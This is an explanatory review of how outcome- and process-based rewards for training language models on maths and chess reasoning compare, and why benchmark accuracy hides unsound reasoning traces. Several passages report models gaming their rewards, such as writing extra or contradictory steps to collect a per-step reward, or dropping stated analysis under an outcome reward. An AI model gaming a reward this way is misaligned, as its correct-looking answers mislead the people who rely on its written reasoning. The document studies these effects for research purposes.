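# Is benchmark accuracy an adequate yardstick for comparing reasoning-training methods in language models?

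## What is being compared, and what does benchmark accuracy measure?

Large language models tend to do better on arithmetic, algebra and programming problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps and the final answer form the model's reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Developers train models to produce such traces in several ways, which differ mainly in what they reward. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct.

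Papers that propose a new training method usually support it with benchmark accuracy, the share of problems in a standard test for which the model's final answer is correct. A recent example, *GRPO-VPS* (2026), compares a new form of process supervision with outcome-supervised and process-supervised methods on accuracy and output length. Accuracy is easy to compute, since a program can compare the final answer with an answer key, and other researchers can check the result. However, it doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning before the answer.

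A grader of reasoning can judge only the text of those lines. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, caution that a written trace does not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. "Sound reasoning" here therefore means only that every written step in the trace is correct.

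### Four ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked solutions, often written by people. For each problem, it adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the worked solution more probable. This is imitation and uses no reward, but Uesato and colleagues still class it as process-based because the model learns to reproduce the steps as well as the answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions. An automatic check compares each final answer with the answer key and returns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less so. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the reward as a function of the answer's correctness alone. Wang,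 Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call RLVR the standard recipe for training language models on reasoning tasks after general training. An older, cruder method, expert iteration on final answers, samples many solutions, discards those with a wrong answer, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

The other two methods replace the answer key with a reward model, a second language model that reads a solution and returns a score. Reinforcement learning can then train the first model to produce solutions that score well. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels to predict whether a solution is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that these labels are flawed, because automatic grading marks a solution as correct even when bad reasoning led to the right answer. Still, training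 against an ORM differs from training against the answer key, because the ORM reads the whole solution and can give different scores to two solutions with the same final answer.

A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from step labels to predict whether each step is correct. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, either a false step or one that must be undone to reach a correct solution. Every step before that point counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. To train a language model with this PRM, they had the model write 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and repeated this until the solution reached a final answer or 15 steps. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions.

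### Selection at test time

Some methods choose among a model's answers without changing its parameters. Majority voting samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Weighted voting, a hybrid of the two, adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

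Best-of-N with a PRM requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. Five steps at 0.95 each yield about 0.77. If one of the five scores 0.1 instead, the product drops to about 0.08, so a single low-scoring step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Selecting among a model's solutions is easy to confuse with training the model, because research on both uses the terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision". Lightman and colleagues used one fixed model at each scale to generate all solutions and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on it. The supervision they compare is that of the reward model, and their accuracy figures measure how well it picks from many sampled solutions. Such a result is evidence about reward models, and learning how to teach a model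 to reason would take a further experiment in which the reward model's scores are used to train the model. Accuracy obtained by voting over dozens of samples calls for the same caution, since it depends on both the model and the voting rule.

### One fraction, four solutions

A schoolroom mistake shows the difference between the rewards. Asked to reduce 16/64, a pupil crosses out the 6 in the numerator and the 6 in the denominator, getting the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate what they call numerical coincidence, one of six ways they found a model reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

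In this invented example, a model in training samples four two-step solutions to the problem. The process columns assume a perfect PRM, which returns 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one.

| Sample | Step 1 | Step 2 | Outcome reward | Outcome advantage (all tokens) | Process rewards | Process advantage (step 1, step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 divides both numbers. | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so 1/4. | 1 | +1 | 1, 1 | +2, +1 |
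| B | Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64. | That leaves 1/4. | 1 | +1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| C | 16 divides both numbers. | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 3, so 1/3. | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| D | 8 divides both numbers. | 16 ÷ 8 = 2 and 64 ÷ 8 = 9, so 2/9. | 0 | −1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |

Sample B earns the full outcome reward but no process reward. Its second step gives the right value, 1/4, but counts as incorrect because it depends on the incorrect first step.

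The advantage columns come from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO scores each sampled solution against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 have a mean of 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Some statistics packages divide by the group size minus one when computing the standard deviation. The advantages would then be ±0.87, and A and B would still tie.) Training makes solutions with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero. GRPO therefore reinforces the digit-cancelling solution as strongly as the sound one.

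In the outcome version of GRPO, every token of a solution receives that solution's advantage. The sentence "16 divides both numbers" therefore gets +1 in sample A but −1 in sample C, where it is equally true, while "Cancel the 6" gets +1. The process version, also in *DeepSeekMath*, normalizes the step rewards across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards. The eight step rewards here again have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so each correct step contributes +1 and each incorrect step −1. As a result, the sign for sample B flips, and the correct opening of sample C goes from −1 to 0.

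Flawed reasoning can earn even more credit than it does in this example, where samples A and B are treated equally. Wang and colleagues note that when rewards are binary, a correct sample's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct samples. If sample A had also been wrong, sample B would have been the only correct sample, and its advantage for cancelling the sixes to get 1/4 would have risen from 1 to √3, or about 1.73. In a group of 16, a lone correct sample gets an advantage of about 3.87, whether or not its reasoning is sound. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a form of solution receives total credit in proportion to how often it appears among the correct samples. If a group's correct samples were three that cancelled digits and one with sound reasoning, they would split the positive credit three to one.

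The original GRPO objective also divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies as a bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that the shorter of two correct samples therefore has more influence on training. If sample B had 15 tokens and sample A had 30, each token of B would carry twice the weight of each token of A. Shortcuts are often shorter than the derivations they replace, so this bias could favor them. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), corrects the length normalization and also drops the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example become +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5. Samples A and B still have equal advantages, because rescaling rewards cannot separate two solutions that received the same reward.

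A model trained on final answers will not necessarily learn to cancel digits, because the trick fails on almost all other fractions. Applied to 26/64, it gives 2/4, but the correct answer is 13/32. Among proper fractions with two-digit terms, it works in only four cases, excluding trivial ones such as 10/20. Training on many fractions would therefore penalize the habit far more often than reward it. The example shows only that, on any single problem where a faulty method happens to give the right answer, an outcome reward does not favor the sound method over the faulty one.

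Some methods of selecting among samples also ignore the reasoning. Majority voting over the four samples returns 1/4. If the system must also display a solution, the rule that Uesato and colleagues used picks at random among the samples with the winning answer, so half the time the reader would see the solution that cancels the sixes. Best-of-N with a good PRM would show sample A, but the benchmark score for the problem is the same either way.

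### Accuracy and its margin of error

For a test of n problems, accuracy is

p = (number of problems with a correct final answer) ÷ n

and its standard error, the typical distance between the measured share and the share the model would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar problems, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The formula treats the problems as independent draws and assumes one graded answer to each. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 1.8 points on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held out from MATH, a harder competition-level set. On a test of 30 problems, it is 7.3 points. The gap between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If one model scores 80% and another 82% on separate samples of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about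 2.5 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. Comparing the models item by item on the same problems usually reduces this error. The formula does not account for variation between training runs with different random seeds.

A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions has the correct final answer. CoT-Pass@K, from Wen and colleagues, also requires the same solution to have a correct trace.

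### Splitting the right answers in two

Every correct answer arrives either through a trace with no wrong step or through a trace with at least one. Uesato and colleagues supply the quantity that separates them, the trace error rate: among problems answered correctly, the share whose reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step. Call it t. Then

accuracy = p(1 − t) + p × t

where the first term covers answers reached soundly and the second covers answers reached through a wrong step. The first term, p(1 − t), is the sound-solution rate, the share of all problems that the model solves with a correct answer and no wrong step.

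Suppose two training methods both produce models with 80% accuracy, but the trace error rate is 4% for the first model and 20% for the second. Out of 1,000 problems, each model answers 800 correctly. The first reaches 32 of those answers through a wrong step, and the second reaches 160 that way. Their sound-solution rates are 0.80 × 0.96 = 76.8% and 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. A benchmark table would show 80% for both models, despite the 12.8-point difference in their sound-solution rates.

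With its trace error rate unchanged, the second method would need 96% accuracy to match the first method's 76.8% rate of sound solutions. At 85%, it would beat the first method's accuracy by five points but still produce fewer sound solutions (68%). Accuracy and soundness therefore rank two methods in opposite orders whenever the more accurate method's lead is too small to make up for its extra faulty traces.

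The split also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer as r + (1 − r)g, where r is the chance of reaching it by reasoning and g is the chance of reaching it some other way, such as by guessing, when reasoning fails. A model that reasons its way to 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess. With free-form answers that are hard to guess, the same model scores close to 60%. Two laboratories could therefore report different accuracies for models that reason equally well because they chose different answer formats.

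The sound-solution rate also has a weakness, since it counts all wrong steps alike. Mang and colleagues give the example of a solver who computes x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks only for the absolute value of x. That slip and the cancelled sixes both make a trace unsound, though a teacher would hardly mark them the same way. Any comparison of trace error rates therefore depends on what the graders counted as an error.

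### Three questions

Readers of a benchmark table may want to know any of three things. The simplest is which model gets more answers right. Accuracy measures this, within its standard error, for problems like those on the test.

Or they may want to know which method taught better reasoning. This is a causal question, so the two models must have started from the same point and differed only in the training being compared. It also concerns the quality of the reasoning steps, which accuracy does not measure.

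How far a reader can rely on a model's written reasoning depends largely on what the reader can check. A teacher with the answer key can discard solutions with wrong answers. Each remaining solution has a 4% chance of containing faulty steps if it came from the first model in the example, and a 20% chance if it came from the second. A student without the key can't filter solutions this way, so the chance of getting one with a wrong answer or faulty steps is 23.2% for the first model and 36% for the second.

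## Do methods with equal accuracy reason equally well?

To test whether methods with equal accuracy reason equally well, a study must grade the reasoning traces as well as the final answers. Uesato and colleagues did this at DeepMind in 2022, in what they called the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a natural-language task. Their 70-billion-parameter model is far weaker than current ones, so its error rates are outdated. The design is still worth examining in detail because human annotators graded the traces and all the trained models started from the same base model.

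### Worked solutions against final answers

Uesato and colleagues compared a process-based method, supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions, with an outcome-based method, expert iteration on final answers. For expert iteration, they started from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, and used the best model from five rounds. The five examples in the prompt were the only human-written steps used in the outcome-based method.

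Both models answered each problem by majority vote over 96 samples. The model trained on worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, and the one trained on final answers got 23.5% wrong. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of that 1.2-point difference is about 1.6 points, so the two are statistically tied on accuracy.

For the traces, annotators read 200 solutions from each model, all with a correct final answer. They saw the dataset's reference solution alongside and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. The trace error rate was 11.4% for the model trained on worked solutions and 19.8% for the outcome-trained model. The sound-solution rates are therefore

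worked solutions: 0.777 × 0.886 = 68.8%

final answers: 0.765 × 0.802 = 61.4%

A gap of about one point in accuracy becomes a gap of about seven points once the faulty traces drop out.

One of the outcome-trained model's faulty traces concerns a classroom with 30 boys, three times as many girls, and a tenth as many nongendered children as boys. The model divides 30 by 10 and, in several lines, gives the result as the number of boys. It then adds 90 girls, 30 boys and 3 nongendered children to get the correct total of 123. The benchmark scores this solution as fully correct, although it would badly confuse a pupil who tried to learn from it.

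### How far the annotators agreed

Each trace error rate is an average over two annotators, who often disagreed. Uesato and colleagues therefore also give a range for each rate. The low end includes only traces in which both annotators marked a mistake, while the high end includes any trace in which at least one did. The range is 4.8% to 18.0% for the model trained on worked solutions and 7.9% to 31.7% for the model trained on final answers. On nearly a quarter of the latter model's traces, only one annotator marked a mistake.

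The model trained on worked solutions has a higher sound-solution rate under both the strict rule (74.0% against 70.5%) and the loose one (63.7% against 52.2%). The size of its lead is much less certain. With the averaged rates, the difference in trace error is 8.4 points, or about 2.3 standard errors for samples of 200. If only the mistakes that both annotators marked count, the difference shrinks to 3.1 points, or about 1.3 standard errors.

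The annotators agreed on whether a trace was sound for 87% of all the evaluation traces. Because most of the traces are sound, two annotators marking at random with the same frequencies would agree on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that faults tend to be subtler in solutions with right answers than in solutions with wrong answers, which often contain one clear mistake.

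Some of the marked faults were also trivial. The paper prints five randomly chosen traces from the outcome-trained model that annotators marked as faulty. In one, the annotator objected to a blank line before the answer, and Uesato and colleagues say they would have passed it. In another, the marked step multiplies 60 by a price of $0.10 with a stray digit many decimal places out, and still gets $6. Faults like these could inflate the outcome-trained model's fault rate in particular, because the other model had learned to imitate the layout of the reference solutions the annotators were looking at.

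### Is reinforcement learning to blame?

The two equally accurate models differ in training method as well as in the kind of feedback. One learned by imitating human text, and the other by reinforcement learning on its own samples. Either difference could account for the extra faulty traces.

A third model helps to separate them. Uesato and colleagues applied expert iteration on final answers to the model trained on worked solutions. Its answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while its trace error did not change significantly (11.4% to 12.1%). The sound-solution rate rose slightly, to 70.1%. Rewarding final answers therefore did little visible damage to a model that had already learned from worked solutions. Most of the 8.4-point gap between the tied models is probably there because the outcome-trained model never had a large set of human solutions to imitate.

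This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the two versions of expert iteration also differed in how many samples they kept. The version that started from worked solutions kept one randomly chosen correct sample per problem, while the version that started from the prompted model kept all correct samples. The difference between 11.4% and 19.8% also doesn't show the effect of process rewards against outcome rewards, because neither model was trained on a process reward.

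### Reward models blur the divide

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to select among samples and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages for all ten combinations that the annotators graded. The sound-solution rates are calculated here from the two error rates.

| Training | Selection among 96 samples | Answer error | Trace error (range) | Sound-solution rate |
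|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) | 68.8 |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) | 61.4 |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) | 70.1 |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) | 81.5 |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) | 82.9 |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) | 73.1 |
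| Worked solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) | 82.6 |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) | 81.5 |
| Worked solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) | 84.3 |
| Worked solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) | 83.8 |

The last two rows come closest to comparing outcome rewards with process rewards. Both models trained first on worked solutions and then on the scores of a reward model, and they finished within half a point of each other on every measure. The model trained with an ORM, which had learned only from final-answer labels, produced reasoning about as sound as that of the model trained with a PRM, which had learned from step labels.

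This seems to be because the ORM had learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues tested both reward models on 162 solutions containing 913 steps. Each step had a process label and the outcome label of its whole solution. The ORM had been trained to predict outcome labels, but its predictions agreed with the process labels more often (85% of the time, versus 77% for the outcome labels).

Part of this result is unsurprising. If a solution begins well and goes wrong later, its first step has the process label "correct" and the outcome label "incorrect", and a reward model given only that step can't predict the later mistake. But the pattern also held on the last step, when the model was given the whole solution. There the two labels differ only when the final answer is right and the trace is faulty, and in those cases the ORM's predictions tended towards the process label. Uesato and colleagues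 suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer internally.

With only 1,560 annotated solutions for training the PRM, Uesato and colleagues started from the ORM's parameters, so the PRM was not purely process-supervised either. The labels "process" and "outcome" therefore describe where the feedback came from but are a poor guide to what the reward model checks.

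Training on ORM scores also appears to remove most of the added reasoning errors in a model trained without worked solutions. With ORM selection in both cases, the trace error is 12.4% after training on final answers and 5.5% after training on ORM scores. However, this improvement comes entirely from traces that one annotator accepted and the other rejected. If a mistake counts only when both annotators mark it, the order reverses, with 2.1% for final answers and 2.6% for ORM scores.

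Uesato and colleagues warn that the ORM's behavior may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result that fits this warning. Language models rewarded only for their final judgment of a solution also became better at locating wrong steps, but the gains were smaller and more uneven for agent tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions, than for mathematics. An agent can fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, in which case there may be no clearly invalid step to find.

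### One starting point, two rewards

A cleaner comparison would start two models from the same point and change only the reward. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with chess puzzles in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. Chess works well for this because an engine can check many of the claims a player makes about a position. They used Stockfish, which is far stronger than any of the language models.

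Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 10,000 synthetic traces that follow a fixed template. A trace considers three candidate moves. For each one it gives any capture, check or mate, the likely continuation, the advantage in pawns and the probability of winning, and it ends by recommending a move. From this common starting point they trained two versions with GRPO. One version received a reward for its chosen move, which a small network computed by estimating the chance of winning after that move, plus the usual small reward for correct formatting. The other version, which they call verifiable process supervision (VPS), received the same rewards and a further one for its reasoning:

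total reward = format reward + move reward + λ × (weighted average of the claim rewards)

They set λ to 1. A simple program extracts each claim from the template and compares it with the engine's analysis. A stated win rate, for example, gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure and none if it is more than 10 points off, with credit falling linearly in between. Another reward, for internal consistency, is given when the recommended move is the one to which the trace gave the highest win rate. During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim that the model still gets wrong. The weight on spotting checks, which is easy, dropped to the minimum within 20 steps, and predicting the continuation ended up with the largest weight.

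| Model | Training | Accuracy | Internal consistency | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.961 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3-8B | + GRPO, move reward | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3-8B | + GRPO, VPS | 0.536 | 0.978 | 0.218 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 0.215 | 0.978 | 0.346 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + GRPO, move reward | 0.541 | 0.312 | 0.732 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | + GRPO, VPS | 0.545 | 0.985 | 0.286 |

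Accuracy here is the share of positions in which the model finds the engine's best move, out of 27 legal moves on average. Both rewards raised it from about 21% to about 54%, and the differences between them are far too small to matter with 1,000 test puzzles. But the move reward left both models' traces less consistent than before reinforcement learning, while VPS kept consistency near its maximum.

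These scores cover all positions, including those where the model chose a bad move, so they do not give a trace error rate. They do limit how often a model could have been both right and consistent. That share is at most the smaller of accuracy and consistency, and at least their sum minus 100%. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it is at most 31.2% with the move reward and at least 53.0% with VPS, a difference of at least 21.8 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it is between 25.5% and 53.4% with the move reward and between 51.4% and 53.6% with VPS. These ranges overlap slightly, and in principle all the inconsistent traces could belong to positions the model got wrong.

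### False claims and missing claims

Kim and colleagues interpret the consistency of 0.312 to mean that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradict its own analysis. Their scoring rules also allow a milder reading, that some of the analysis may be missing rather than contradicted. A trace with missing reasoning gets the worst possible score on every measure that applies. If a trace omits the win rate for a move, the program records an error of 100 percentage points, so a model that stops stating win rates scores as badly as one that states absurd ones.

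This clearly happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B. After training on the move reward, its average win-rate error was 1.0, the maximum, and its consistency was 0.0. A model is very unlikely to be wrong by 100 points about every move, so it had almost certainly dropped the win rates from its traces. Meanwhile, its predicted continuations matched the engine's slightly better than before reinforcement learning (0.321 against 0.297). Kim and colleagues observe that models trained with the move reward often give nearly identical win rates for all the moves, or give none.

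A shorter trace that leaves out a number is less informative, but it is unsound in the sense used here only if it contains a wrong step. Measures of whether a trace's statements are correct give better evidence of unsoundness. Qwen3-8B correctly identified captures 39.9% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.5% after training on the move reward and 61.5% after VPS. A wrong statement about a capture is a clear mistake, because the board shows whether a piece stands on a square. However, this measure doesn't distinguish missed captures from invented ones.

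### Marking with the training rubric

A more basic problem with the comparison is that VPS was rewarded for win-rate accuracy, continuation and consistency, which are also measures in the results, while the alternative wasn't. The high scores of VPS show that the reward worked, but they are weaker evidence that the model reasons better in any wider sense. This overlap does not explain why the scores fell under the move reward, since the fine-tuned model hadn't received the reasoning rewards either.

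Kim and colleagues have two further results that are relevant to the objection. In one, they altered the win rates in finished traces so that a different move came out on top. This changed the model's answer in 93.6% of positions for VPS and in 41.5% for the model with the move reward, so the VPS model's answers depend much more on the written trace. But the consistency reward trains exactly this dependence, so the test isn't fully independent of the training.

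Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment in mathematics, using GSM8K and a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. Here the reasoning rewards covered step arithmetic (the share of written calculations that are correct) and answer consistency (whether the final answer matches the conclusion of the trace). Accuracy was nearly the same with the outcome reward (0.760) and with VPS (0.763), but VPS scored higher on step arithmetic (0.905 against 0.658) and answer consistency (0.889 against 0.621).

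They then trained two more versions, each with only one of the reasoning rewards. The version with the consistency reward scored 0.863 on step arithmetic, and the version with the arithmetic reward scored 0.817 on answer consistency. Each scored far above the outcome-trained model on a measure its reasoning reward did not include. This is the best evidence in the paper that VPS does more than teach a model to pass the checks it is trained on. Both measures are still narrow, because a trace can have correct arithmetic throughout and still add up the wrong quantities.

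The GSM8K figures also differ from the abstract, where Kim and colleagues write that outcome-only training degrades step-level arithmetic in mathematics. For Qwen3-0.6B, the step-level score rose slightly, from 0.638 after fine-tuning to 0.658 after outcome-only training. In a repeat with the base version of the model, it fell from 0.669 to 0.618. Answer consistency fell in both cases.

### Checkpoints with matched accuracy

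In the comparisons so far, the methods happened to reach nearly equal accuracy. Kim and colleagues also matched accuracy on purpose, to test whether GRPO with the move reward could teach sound reasoning to a model that had never seen the template. Such a model writes free-form traces, which a simple program can't check, so they used language models to judge them.

Kim and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They took the most accurate GRPO-only checkpoint and matched it with a VPS checkpoint of about the same accuracy, usually from earlier in training, so that differences in playing strength would not affect the comparison. They also included the GRPO-only checkpoint from the same training step as the VPS one, to control for the length of training. Three judges (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) then scored the traces from 1 to 5 for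 relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency.

For Qwen3-8B, the matched accuracies were 0.507 for GRPO alone and 0.505 for VPS, and the average scores were 2.58 for GRPO alone and 3.42 for VPS. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both methods had an accuracy of 0.539, and the scores were 2.27 and 3.27. All three judges preferred VPS overall. The Llama model with GRPO alone scored slightly better at the earlier checkpoint (2.41) than at its most accurate one.

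Other studies could usefully match models on accuracy, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning reward. The VPS model had been fine-tuned on 10,000 traces based on engine analysis and the GRPO-only model had not, so the difference in scores could come from the fine-tuning, the reasoning reward or both. A fine-tuned model trained with the move reward would have settled this, but the comparison did not include one.

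The judges' instructions also favor the template. The relevance and completeness instructions tell the judge not to assess whether the stated evaluations are numerically accurate. The clarity instructions give higher marks for concrete evidence such as win rates, which the template requires traces to include, whether or not the figures are true. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was widest on clarity (1.32 points) and narrowest on relevance (0.36), the score that depends most on a justification specific to the position. The judges thus mainly found that VPS traces are fuller and more specific. To check the judges, Kim and colleagues had one person rate 50 traces, and the ratings correlated well with those of Claude Opus 4.6.

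Models with equal accuracy can write out different reasoning even when they are trained on the same reward. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the move reward with two different limits on output length. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on traces of about 200 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, it often went through the legal moves one after another without analyzing them. The two versions were about equally accurate.

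### A process reward with less valid traces

In the studies discussed so far, the model trained with more attention to its steps had the better traces. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got a different result. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO, varying only the reward. Besides the usual outcome reward, they used a process reward equal to the share of steps whose result matched an intermediate calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The other rewards mixed the two.

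They report accuracy on the full test set and examine traces for 45 test questions, 15 each from short, medium and long problems. A trace is valid if it contains no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps. Length deviation is the difference in the number of steps between the trace and the reference solution. The step ratio is the share of steps that would earn the process reward.

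| Training | Accuracy | Trace validity | Length deviation | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Process reward | 63.73% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
| Outcome reward | 53.75% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy, ten points above the outcome reward, but the worst traces on every measure. Its length deviation of 6.49 is large, since two-thirds of the 45 reference solutions have five steps or fewer. These results, from Palandye and colleagues' own table, are the opposite of their abstract's claim that process-only training yields traces with "higher step validity and lower deviation from ground-truth chain length". That description would fit the mixture with 90% process reward, which beats the outcome reward on all four measures.

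Palandye and colleagues suggest that the traces are long because rewarding each correct step gives a model an incentive to write more steps. When they had GPT-4o classify the errors, it often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in the process-only model's traces, and faulty derivations and arithmetic in the outcome-trained model's. The process reward compares individual numbers with a reference but does not check whether one step follows from another, so a model can score well with a trace that wanders or contradicts itself.

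How much weight can 45 questions bear? Validity scores of 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 valid traces. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 45 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.096

so the gap of 0.18 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The gap between the process reward and the 90% mixture is much firmer, at nearly four standard errors. These calculations treat the samples as independent, although all the models answered the same 45 questions. Palandye and colleagues define validity but don't specify who or what applied the definition.

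Having only one training run per reward is a bigger problem than the number of questions. By the same kind of calculation, the ten-point accuracy gap is about five standard errors, but that leaves out variation between runs. One of the other mixtures, with 10% process reward, scored 49.30%, lower than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but chance differences between runs could produce the same dip. They acknowledge that without repeated runs, their accuracy differences are indicative and not statistically confirmed.

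There is also some doubt about the accuracy figure. Palandye and colleagues describe it as final-answer accuracy, but the quantity they took from their training software is labelled as a mean reward. In walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, a guide from an online course, the two are separate entries. An accuracy should correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The outcome reward's 53.75% does, at 709 of the 1,319 test questions, but the process reward's 63.73% does not, since 840 correct answers would give 63.68% and 841 would give 63.76%. This may only be a rounding or copying error. But if the software was averaging the process reward, the ten-point lead compares the share of matching steps in one model with the share of correct answers in another.

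### Which way the hidden difference runs

Accuracy can hide worse reasoning in models trained on either outcomes or process rewards. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, models trained only on outcomes were as accurate as the models they were compared with but had worse reasoning traces. In the experiment by Palandye and colleagues, the model trained only on a process reward gave more accurate answers but had worse traces. Readers therefore can't correct accuracy comparisons by discounting the scores of models trained on final answers.

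The evidence is stronger for the first direction than for the second. Human annotators support the first, though they disagreed widely and the evidence covers only one old model, and the chess results show large gaps despite a shared starting point. The second depends on 45 questions and a single training run per reward, but it is plausible because process rewards differ in what they check. Kim and colleagues rewarded agreement between the steps and the conclusion, and consistency stayed high. Palandye and colleagues rewarded only matching intermediate results, and contradictions were among the faults that GPT-4o found most often in the traces.

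## Which kind of reward gives the higher accuracy?

In published results, which kind of reward gives the higher accuracy depends on how the reward is used. When a reward model picks one of many finished solutions, a process reward model has usually found right answers more often than an outcome reward model. When the reward trains the model that writes the solutions, process rewards have helped less, and most of the better results come from methods that also keep the outcome reward.

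### OpenAI's case for step labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between models trained with a PRM and models trained with an ORM. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two with a stronger base model (GPT-4), harder problems and far more labels. Annotators read model-written solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, in most cases stopping at the first negative one. They produced about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had 1,560 annotated solutions.

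For each of 500 held-out problems, the GPT-4 model wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method chose one answer. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4% and the majority vote on 69.6%. If the two reward models had been tested on separate sets of problems, the gap in their accuracy would be about 2.1 standard errors. The evidence is probably stronger than that, because both chose from the same solutions. The PRM's lead also grew as the number of solutions increased.

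Lightman and colleagues then tested the reward models on recent exams, released after the base model's training data was collected. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
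| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

(The paper's text gives a total of 224 questions, but these counts add up to 234.) The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, which are American end-of-course tests. It came closest to the PRM on the AMC, a mathematics competition whose problems resemble those in MATH. Part of the PRM's nine-point lead therefore seems to come from the ORM transferring badly to unfamiliar material.

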